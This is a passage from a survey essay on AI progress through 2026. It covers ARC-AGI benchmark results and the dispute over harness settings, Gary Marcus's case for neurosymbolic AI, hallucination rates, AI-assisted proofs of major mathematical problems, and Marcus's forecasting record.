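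A human score of 100% means that at least one person solved each puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests. The average person solved 76% of ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of ARC-AGI-2. For the third version, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished each level. The median excludes people who gave up, so a typical player does worse than the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

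### o3 and Chollet's forecast

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, the successor to OpenAI's first reasoning model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles within the $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. For the higher score, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* puts the cost of that run at $4,500 per puzzle, or $450,000 for the set, and reports that it fell to $12 per puzzle within about a year.

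Six months earlier, Chollet had doubted that an LLM would reach 80% within a year. He was wrong, but not by much, since o3 missed 80% when it kept to the spending limit, and OpenAI had trained it on ARC's public training puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also weaker on this test, scoring 53% at medium effort according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the test's second version.

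Chollet called the preview's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but not AGI, because o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that o3 worked by searching through possible chains of thought, which he described as programs written in natural language. Nat McAleese, then at OpenAI, said more simply that o1 was "just" an LLM trained with RL and that o3 was a scaled-up version of it. If McAleese was right, the LLM itself had learned to search, though combining many attempts was a separate step.

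In the same announcement, Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would get over 95%. He also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### From 3% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2

The forecast about o3 was correct by a wide margin. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at medium effort, and no other model did better. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% as noise.

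That year's contest offered a Grand Prize for an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%, but nobody won it. The top entry, NVARC, scored 24.03% at $0.20 per puzzle. According to NVIDIA, two of its researchers had fine-tuned a model with only 4 billion parameters. The model also trained briefly on each new puzzle's examples before answering, and it produced the output grid directly instead of writing a program. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq used GPT-5.2 to score 75% for under $8 per puzzle, but on the public set, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

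ARC Prize saw the value of "refinement loops", in which a system proposes an answer, gets feedback and revises it, as the lesson of 2025. In its analysis of the results, it still held that AGI needed new ideas. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report, also warned about a new kind of contamination, in which a model has practised the kind of puzzle used in the test without having seen the hidden ones. Google's Gemini 3 had used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning without being told it, so ARC-style puzzles were probably common in its training data.

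A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25% on the private set, and three other teams also passed the 85% threshold (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). These are probably the most convincing results on ARC-AGI-2, because the entries ran offline and could not use a company's largest model.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked system that uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open LLM with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle separately. Each copy writes a program to turn the input grids into the output grids, tests it on the examples, and revises it if it fails. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers.

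Much of the work went into making the model fit on the contest's computers. The model would need 352 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but the four graphics processors allowed for ARC-AGI-2 have 96 in total. Frieder's system removes parts of the model and stores many of the remaining parameters in 3 bits each. A small second model drafts text for the large one to check, which speeds up text generation. One of the submissions also used weights trained further with reinforcement learning. The best submission scored 87.22% on Kaggle's public leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles despite its name. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

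Models that are not LLMs can solve at least some of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two official scores

Early results on ARC-AGI-3 resembled the situation in 2024. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. By September, a model had scored almost 100%. The table lists official scores for 2026. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize now also reports scores with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning as well.

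| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

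The second column of scores exists because of a dispute in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but not simple games. Its researchers looked at the attempts and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including Sol's early observations.

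OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other used compaction instead of deleting old messages. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's new score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is doubtful. The article says Opus 5's score was four times the previous record, so it seems to come from the hidden games, and Sol had done worse on those than on the public ones.

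Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point about the settings. According to The Decoder, he allows general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He admitted that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs.

GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the settings matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

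| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

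With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference, and every run cost less than the matching run in the standard harness. In the standard harness, the model probably used much of its extra thinking to recover what it had already worked out. People were still far cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 for the best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts.

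The adapter seems the fairer test of whether a model can learn a new game, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago and don't have to start each move with only their notes. But the standard harness is a useful test of how well a model chooses what to keep, which is part of the memory problem that Hassabis considers unsolved. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

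### Harnesses built for the games

Zeng and colleagues went much further than changing two settings. They built Schema, a harness in which the model first decides which parts of the grid are objects, then writes the rules of the game as a program. The model checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to plan, and revises it when a prediction fails. This is close to LeCun's idea of planning with a world model, except that the world model is readable code.

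*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a simpler system, with one agent, a memory and 50 lines of written guidance. The agent attaches a prediction to each batch of actions, so each batch tests a prediction. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the 25 public games with different software around it.

| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
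| Kept reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Schema scored about 99% with two Claude models. These scores are somewhat generous, because when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

In August, NVIDIA reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games when run inside AVO, an agent system the company had first used to speed up software for graphics processors. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor program that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. The system completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA warns that this result is not directly comparable with the official 30% for Opus 5, because the reasoning setting and nearly everything around the model were different.

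None of these results come from the private games, and harnesses can overfit to games their developers know. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report, describes an early harness from Symbolica AI that solved all three games then available. When ARC Prize tried early harnesses on a wider set of games, one harness, using the same model, scored 97% on one game and 0% on another. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which presents another system that writes the rules as code, therefore calls the private games the decisive test.

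Both the model and the harness, the software around it, contributed to the public scores. In the system from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, replacing GPT-5.5 with Sol raised the score from 50.2% to 85.1%. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) found that all four agent designs it compared did better with a stronger model. But GPT-6 Astra then scored over 96% on hidden games with only the adapter. The elaborate harnesses seem to have made models do things, such as stating a prediction and checking it, that a better model already did without them.

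The contest gives separate evidence from games that no company could have recorded. According to Faisal, the research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Frieder's system, which reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard, tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It learns each game only through its context and files, because its weights stay fixed while it plays. The one exception is a planned switch to an RL-trained version after six hours.

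### GPT-6 Astra's notes

ARC Prize published some of the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing. The model described each game in a compact code of its own. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player is facing. Another is an ordered plan for lengthening and shortening coloured mechanisms. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise.

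Astra also built tools when it was given a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving guards. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened on the screen.

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought AI systems might solve the games but would need much more exploration than people. Instead, once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

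Chollet defines intelligence in terms of both how much experience a system needs and what it knew at the start. Within a single game, GPT-6 Astra needed less experience than the human testers did, but it had read far more than any of them, so the comparison is incomplete. Chollet's tests try to deal with this difference by using only basic ideas that everyone already has, such as objects and counting.

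### LLMs, program synthesis, or both

Someone who expects LLMs to reach AGI can reasonably say that LLMs have passed a test designed to expose their limits. GPT-6 Astra has a pretrained token predictor at its core, and the adapter contains no knowledge about the games. Training on ARC-style puzzles makes it hard to say whether any model has met the exact condition Chollet gave Patel in 2024, a score of 80% on the original test without such training. But the scores on two later versions, one of them in a completely different format, go beyond what he asked for.

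Chollet can reply that the systems passed the tests by doing program synthesis. Frieder's agents propose programs, test them on examples and revise them, which is very close to the guided search he has recommended for years. Even without tools, Astra wrote down rules and symbols and reasoned with them. Models that only continued text never did well, and scores rose once developers trained models to reason and let them try things out. However, AVO completed the public games by interacting with them directly, without an added layer for writing the rules as programs, which is evidence against this reading.

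The two readings are mostly compatible. Chollet was right that solving a new problem requires searching for and testing solutions while working on it, and that larger pretraining runs would not give LLMs this ability. But he overestimated how hard it would be to get LLMs to do this, since o3 arrived only six months after his interview with Patel. Developers trained the LLM with RL and gave it ordinary tools, such as Python and a place to save files. They did not have to replace the LLM or design a special language of operations.

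Program search without a neural network, as in AlexNot, remains far behind. The systems that now do well on Chollet's tests are built on LLMs, so the off-ramp claim is hard to defend on this evidence.

### What the tests leave out

ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, and it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal. Scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a system would do work in which the goal is unclear or the same action can have different results.

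*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a critique of the claims made for o3, objected that each of the original puzzles has one correct answer, which follows from the simplest rule that fits, and that the solver never has to look for information. The last of these objections doesn't apply to ARC-AGI-3, because players have to explore. But each game is still separate, so an agent can forget everything it learned when the next one begins. A perfect score is no evidence of the continual learning that Sutton wants, and very little evidence about LeCun's domestic robot.

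ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. The organisers think the past year showed that AI can work through open problems once someone has stated them formally, but who comes up with those problems remains an open question. Hassabis similarly distinguishes between solving a conjecture and proposing one.

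Each test has been beaten faster than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years until o3, ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 20 months until a contest entry passed 85%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months until Astra scored 99.9%. By Chollet's criterion, AGI had not arrived in March 2026, because ARC Prize could still make games that people solved and the best models could not. Results on ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to interpret. Most people can learn a simple game in a few minutes, but many would struggle to invent something new on request, and Chollet's criterion only counts tests that ordinary people can pass.

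## Marcus on unreliable generalisation and the case for symbols

Long before anyone built an LLM, Gary Marcus argued that neural networks needed explicit symbols. He thinks a network does well on cases that resemble its training data and badly on others, however much data it has seen. He therefore expects LLMs to keep inventing facts and breaking simple rules. He proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with variables, rules and programs that treat every input the same way. He also wants an explicit world model, a record of what exists and what has happened that the system can consult and correct.

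### Rules and resemblance

In the late 1990s Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers from its input to its output. The training examples were all even, so they ended in 0. The network learned to copy new even numbers, but given an odd number such as 1011 it tended to produce 1010. Each output digit had its own connections, and those for the last digit had only learned to produce 0. Most people would guess that the rule is "repeat the input", a rule that requires a variable that can stand for any digit.

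Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument about English verbs. They thought children learn irregular past tenses partly by resemblance, so that "sing, sang" helps with "ring, rang". But a child can add "-ed" to a verb that sounds like nothing they have heard before. They argued that this required an abstract rule, which the networks of the time could not learn.

### Multiplication

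In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) applied the same argument to LLMs. His example was MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT and 100% for a pocket calculator. MathGLM's score fell as the numbers got longer.

To multiply 47,323 by 19,223, a child works out 25 single-digit products, carrying and adding as needed. The same procedure works for numbers of any length. Memorising answers would not work, because there are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers and MathGLM's 50 million training records could cover at most 0.6% of them. For ten-digit numbers, the share is almost zero. Marcus concluded that MathGLM was generalising by similarity and had never learned the procedure.

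The falling score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model that knew the procedure but sometimes slipped would show the same kind of decline, as would a slightly careless person. If such a model gets 85% of five-digit problems right, it must get each of the 25 products right about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would get 53% of ten-digit problems right and about 8% of twenty-digit ones.

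Later work also counts against his claim that an LLM never learns such a procedure. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, to write out its working, then gradually removed the working from the training examples. The model could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. There are nearly 10¹⁸ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so it cannot have memorised the answers. But it had trained on numbers of that length, and it still made errors that a calculator would not.

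A current model with access to a computer can multiply numbers of any length exactly by writing and running a line of code. This is the usual solution in practice, and it is the kind of hybrid system Marcus recommended. In 2023 he wrote that "some kind of hybrid may well work" but that LLMs on their own were stuck.

### Invented facts

Marcus explains invented facts in much the same way. A network trained on many biographies can produce a plausible one for anybody, but it has no separate record of the person to check the details against. One of his favourite examples is a chatbot's false statement that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta.

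A test by the firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models cannot search or use other tools, and the instructions tell them to decline if they aren't confident. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

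The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right, not among all its answers. A model that got 60 of 100 questions right and had a rate of 59% would have answered about 24 of the other 40 wrongly.

When the test launched in November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about half of the questions wrongly. Only 3 of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones, so newer scores are not strictly comparable with these.

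| Model | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

Marcus was right that the problem would persist. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answers more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but still guesses on most of the questions it cannot answer.

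The differences between models are harder to explain on his account. All four are LLMs, so if the architecture made invention unavoidable, their rates should be more alike. Jackson and colleagues favour another explanation, that most tests reward lucky guesses but not admitting ignorance, so developers end up training models to guess. That would make the problem largely one of training. However, a model can also get a low rate by refusing too many questions, which makes it less useful.

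### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of Marcus's argument because proving a new result requires following rules exactly over many steps. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, thought AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. He said that language models tended to bridge gaps with plausible filler.

Two months later OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, estimates that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing. The proof built on an approach by two human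 mathematicians, and researchers dispute who deserves credit for the rest.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts 706 significant ones, while Quanta counted 377. One of them came close to the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by little more than √n. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and most mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

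Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. He wrote that from there "Claude far outpaced me".

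Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers. One proof constructs a function with a zero repeated many times at the same point, which mathematicians detect by differentiating the function. This method has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because they can't be differentiated in the same way. Claude proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

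The released proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain it. A Lean proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. It has no opinion on whether an idea is promising, and it cannot tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore describes four separate checks:

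- Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two programs compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement, and found them identical.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

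In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) checked the theorems himself and found that they depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. So the hypothesis is proved, though mathematicians do not yet understand why the proof works. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still takes thirteen intermediate results as given.

### Marcus's response

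Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". But he thought current AI could not have found it alone, because a brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months. He also stressed how much the proof depended on Lean and Mathlib, which hundreds of people had spent years writing. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

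He is probably right that this proof needed human guidance. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reaches the same conclusion, but it also says that other recent AI results did not need a guide, which weakens his wider point. Most of the October proofs came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 035*, which summarises Quanta's reporting.

The charge of brute force rests partly on the proof's length, which Marcus gave as 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge, who had supplied that figure, admitted the day after Marcus's post that it was a joke. The true length was about 60,000 pages. Others soon cut the Lean code from 17 million lines to roughly 76,000, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Most of the original seems to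 have been padding, so its length is weak evidence of how much searching the proof required.

Two days after the release, when hardly anyone could have read the proof, Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, it had introduced no new techniques or concepts. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If Tao was right, Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue will look poor once people understand the proof.

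His complaint about the October release is stronger. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor how often the model failed. Without that information, he wrote, it was impossible to tell whether the system was a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that works only in mathematics. A hundred solved problems would be better evidence of the model's reliability if it had attempted 150 than if it had attempted 100,000.

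### When a model with a tool is neurosymbolic

In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that the leading companies were adopting his approach without admitting it. Their newest models did better when they could run code, which is symbolic. Whether this vindicates him depends on how broadly one defines "neurosymbolic". The computer scientist Henry Kautz has proposed a set of categories for neurosymbolic systems, and the simplest covers any network that takes in and puts out symbols. Words are symbols, so every LLM would qualify, and any LLM's success would count in Marcus's favour.

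AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, is a much clearer case. People translated each problem into Lean. The network proposed a step, Lean applied it and returned what remained to be proved, and a search program tried alternatives when an approach failed. Lean also supplied the rewards during training. Together with a second system for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and finished one point short of a gold medal. Rajguru (2026), in *How DeepMind AlphaProof Nexus Cracks 56-Year-Old Math*, describes a successor that also puts a language model in a loop with Lean.

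A year after AlphaProof's silver-medal result, general-purpose LLMs from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. They wrote their proofs in English, without Lean or any other tool, and people graded them. Alexander Wei of OpenAI told Scientific American that his team had wanted methods that might also work outside mathematics. The LLMs' results are probably the best evidence against the view that an LLM needs a symbolic system to reason.

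One way to decide such cases is to remove the symbolic part and see what the system can no longer do. LLMs lose their perfect accuracy on long multiplications without a calculator or code, but they could still win Olympiad gold and do some original research without Lean. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, an essay on Marcus's own Substack, notes that a model solved a well-known geometry problem in May 2026 by chain-of-thought reasoning, without the elaborate software that earlier systems had used. When OpenAI released ten results in August, it said that the model had translated its arguments into Lean afterwards.

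In those cases, Lean did more to make the results trustworthy than to make them possible, but that still matters a great deal. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had. Unchecked LLMs still make the kind of mistake Marcus describes, and a symbolic program catches it.

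GPT-6 Astra used symbols in the notes it wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product created and used symbolic world models. He was right that a capable system would benefit from such models. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, nobody built a symbolic component into Astra. A network seems to have learned to write the symbols and reason with them, as many of his opponents expected.

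Marcus can fairly answer that he never ruled this out. He wrote in 2023 that his work would be done when researchers found out how to learn such abstractions from data "reliably". He now says the key question is how robust Astra's ability is, and that nobody can judge this well while OpenAI says so little about how the system works.

### Success where nothing checks the answer

Marcus's most important remaining objection is that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. The program Lean can reliably check a billion attempted proofs, however persuasively they are written, so a company can train a model on the ones that succeed. Nobody has an equivalent program for checking a medical diagnosis or a business plan. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

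In November, five days after Alpöge's release, a physicist on OpenAI's reasoning team posted an 83-page paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity, which he had developed with GPT-6 Astra over about 400 million tokens. The Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the Riemann proof within a day, but physicists were still arguing about the gravity paper when VentureBeat described it. Neither a proof checker nor a quick experiment can settle whether the theory describes nature.

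Even in mathematics, some judgements are hard to automate. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean-checked proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the informal claims. For the Riemann hypothesis, human experts had made that judgement in advance.

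Results on ordinary work, such as the Epoch AI tests that Hong describes, mostly support Marcus. But models have also progressed on tasks that can't be checked automatically. GPT-6.2 Astra leads a test by Artificial Analysis in which people rate interactive 3D scenes. It also scored 79 on the company's preliminary robotics test, which already needs harder tasks.

Marcus may be right that the methods behind the Riemann proof will not negotiate a contract, but AI could still change the world a great deal through the things that can be tested. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", which would include most software, much of engineering and a good deal of AI research.

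### Moving goalposts

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, has no patience with this kind of reply. In September he described a "neverending shell game" in which people announce that AI's latest feat was always going to happen, then name something AI cannot yet do as the real test. When AI does that too, they name something else. He said that he had been wrong too, but had at least changed his mind.

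Aaronson did not name Marcus when he made the charge, and few people on any side expected the Riemann proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected it around 2035. But the charge is fair to put to Marcus, and he has made enough dated statements to test it.

His bets fix the goalposts in advance. In mid-2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that by 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five tasks:

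- Watch a film and explain what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description.
- Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check.

Musk did not take the bet. He also ignored a $1 million offer in 2024, after predicting that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

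Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet in December 2024. It kept all the tasks except cooking and added six:

- Write biographies without inventing facts.
- Write legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Master almost any new video game within hours.
- Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
- Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.
- Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

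If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least about 91% sure of winning.

Marcus brought up this bet when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of Nvidia agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it. Marcus invited people to try Astra on the ten tasks and said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them.

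| Prediction or verdict | Date | Outcome by December 2026 | Marcus's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | March 2022 | Wrong about progress, right that unreliability would persist | Declared diminishing returns "confirmed" in November 2024 |
| AI will do at most two of five tasks by 2029 (offered to Musk) | Mid-2022 | Open | Reused four of the tasks in the Brundage bet |
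| No AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (offered to Musk) | April 2024 | Correct | Repeated the forecast in January 2025 |
| Checkable methods will help mathematics more than other fields | 2024 | Correct so far | Claimed it as a success in November 2026 |
| AI will do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 (Brundage) | December 2024 | Open | Knew of none done by September 2026 |
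| Agents will be overhyped and unreliable in 2025, outside narrow uses | January 2025 | Mostly correct | Still thinks AI is too untrustworthy for many uses |
| AI companies' valuations could start to fall in 2025 | January 2025 | Wrong | Still thinks profits do not justify the investment |
| GPT-5 is "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" | August 2025 | Fair about the launch, a poor guide to what followed | Said GPT-6 Astra appeared to be a genuine advance |
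| No AGI in 2026 | December 2025 | Correct by demanding definitions; Brockman and Huang disagree | Said the Riemann proof did not mean AGI had arrived |
| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI will grow in 2026 | December 2025 | Correct | Felt vindicated by Astra's symbolic notes |

This is a better record than his critics tend to admit, but several of the correct predictions were safe. Few researchers expected AGI in 2025, for example. His boldest claim, that deep learning was hitting a wall, was misleading about the trend, as GPT-4 came out a year later. His verdict on GPT-5 was misleading in the same way. METR put that model's time horizon at over two hours, about 50% longer than that of o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

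Marcus can defend himself fairly well against the narrow charge of moving the goalposts, since his tasks have hardly changed since 2022. His judgement of how close AI has come to completing them is less convincing. Models now write extremely long Lean proofs, so it is hard to believe that they are far from translating published proofs into Lean, even if "any published proof" is a very high standard. Astra has mastered unfamiliar games, though only small ones on a grid. Success on the film, novel and legal brief tasks depends on how often a model makes something up, and the latest hallucination rates suggest that the result could vary greatly with which company's model the judges choose.

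## How the proposed successors compare with language models since 2022

LLMs and their four proposed successors have mostly been applied to different problems since 2022. The table gives a leading result for each approach on the same measures. Any system with a pretrained token predictor at its core counts as an LLM, and the table notes where a successor's result depends on an LLM. A dash means the approach has no notable result.

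| Measure | LLM systems | World models | Learning from experience | Program synthesis | Neurosymbolic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Most work done in text, code or images | Video, simulation, simple robot tasks | One game or control problem at a time | Puzzles, formulas, data formatting | Mathematics and logic |
| Coding | About half of tasks that take a person a week | – | Faster sorting routines (AlphaDev, 2023) | Short programs from examples | – |
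| Mathematics | Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI); Riemann hypothesis (Claude, with a human guide) | – | Faster matrix multiplication (AlphaTensor, 2022) | Known equations rediscovered | Olympiad silver (AlphaProof, with an LLM) |
| Novel puzzles | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | – | – | 13% on ARC-AGI-2 | 32% on ARC-AGI-2, with an LLM |
| Robot manipulation | Tidying unfamiliar homes, with many mistakes | Moving a cup, 80% of attempts | Assembly tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours' practice (HIL-SERL, 2024) | – | – |
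| Driving | One part of Waymo's system | Waymo's simulator | Beating champions at drone racing (Swift, 2023) | – | – |
| Products | Over $100 billion a year in revenue | Video and 3D generators | Mostly inside LLM products | Excel's Flash Fill | Mostly LLMs with code tools |
| Sample efficiency | Poor in pretraining, good within a session | 62 hours of robot video, after a million hours of other video | Atari games from two hours of play | A rule from two or three examples | Depends on the parts |
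| Money | OpenAI: $50 billion on compute in 2026 | AMI Labs: $1.03 billion raised | Ineffable Intelligence: $1.1 billion raised | No published total | No separate total |

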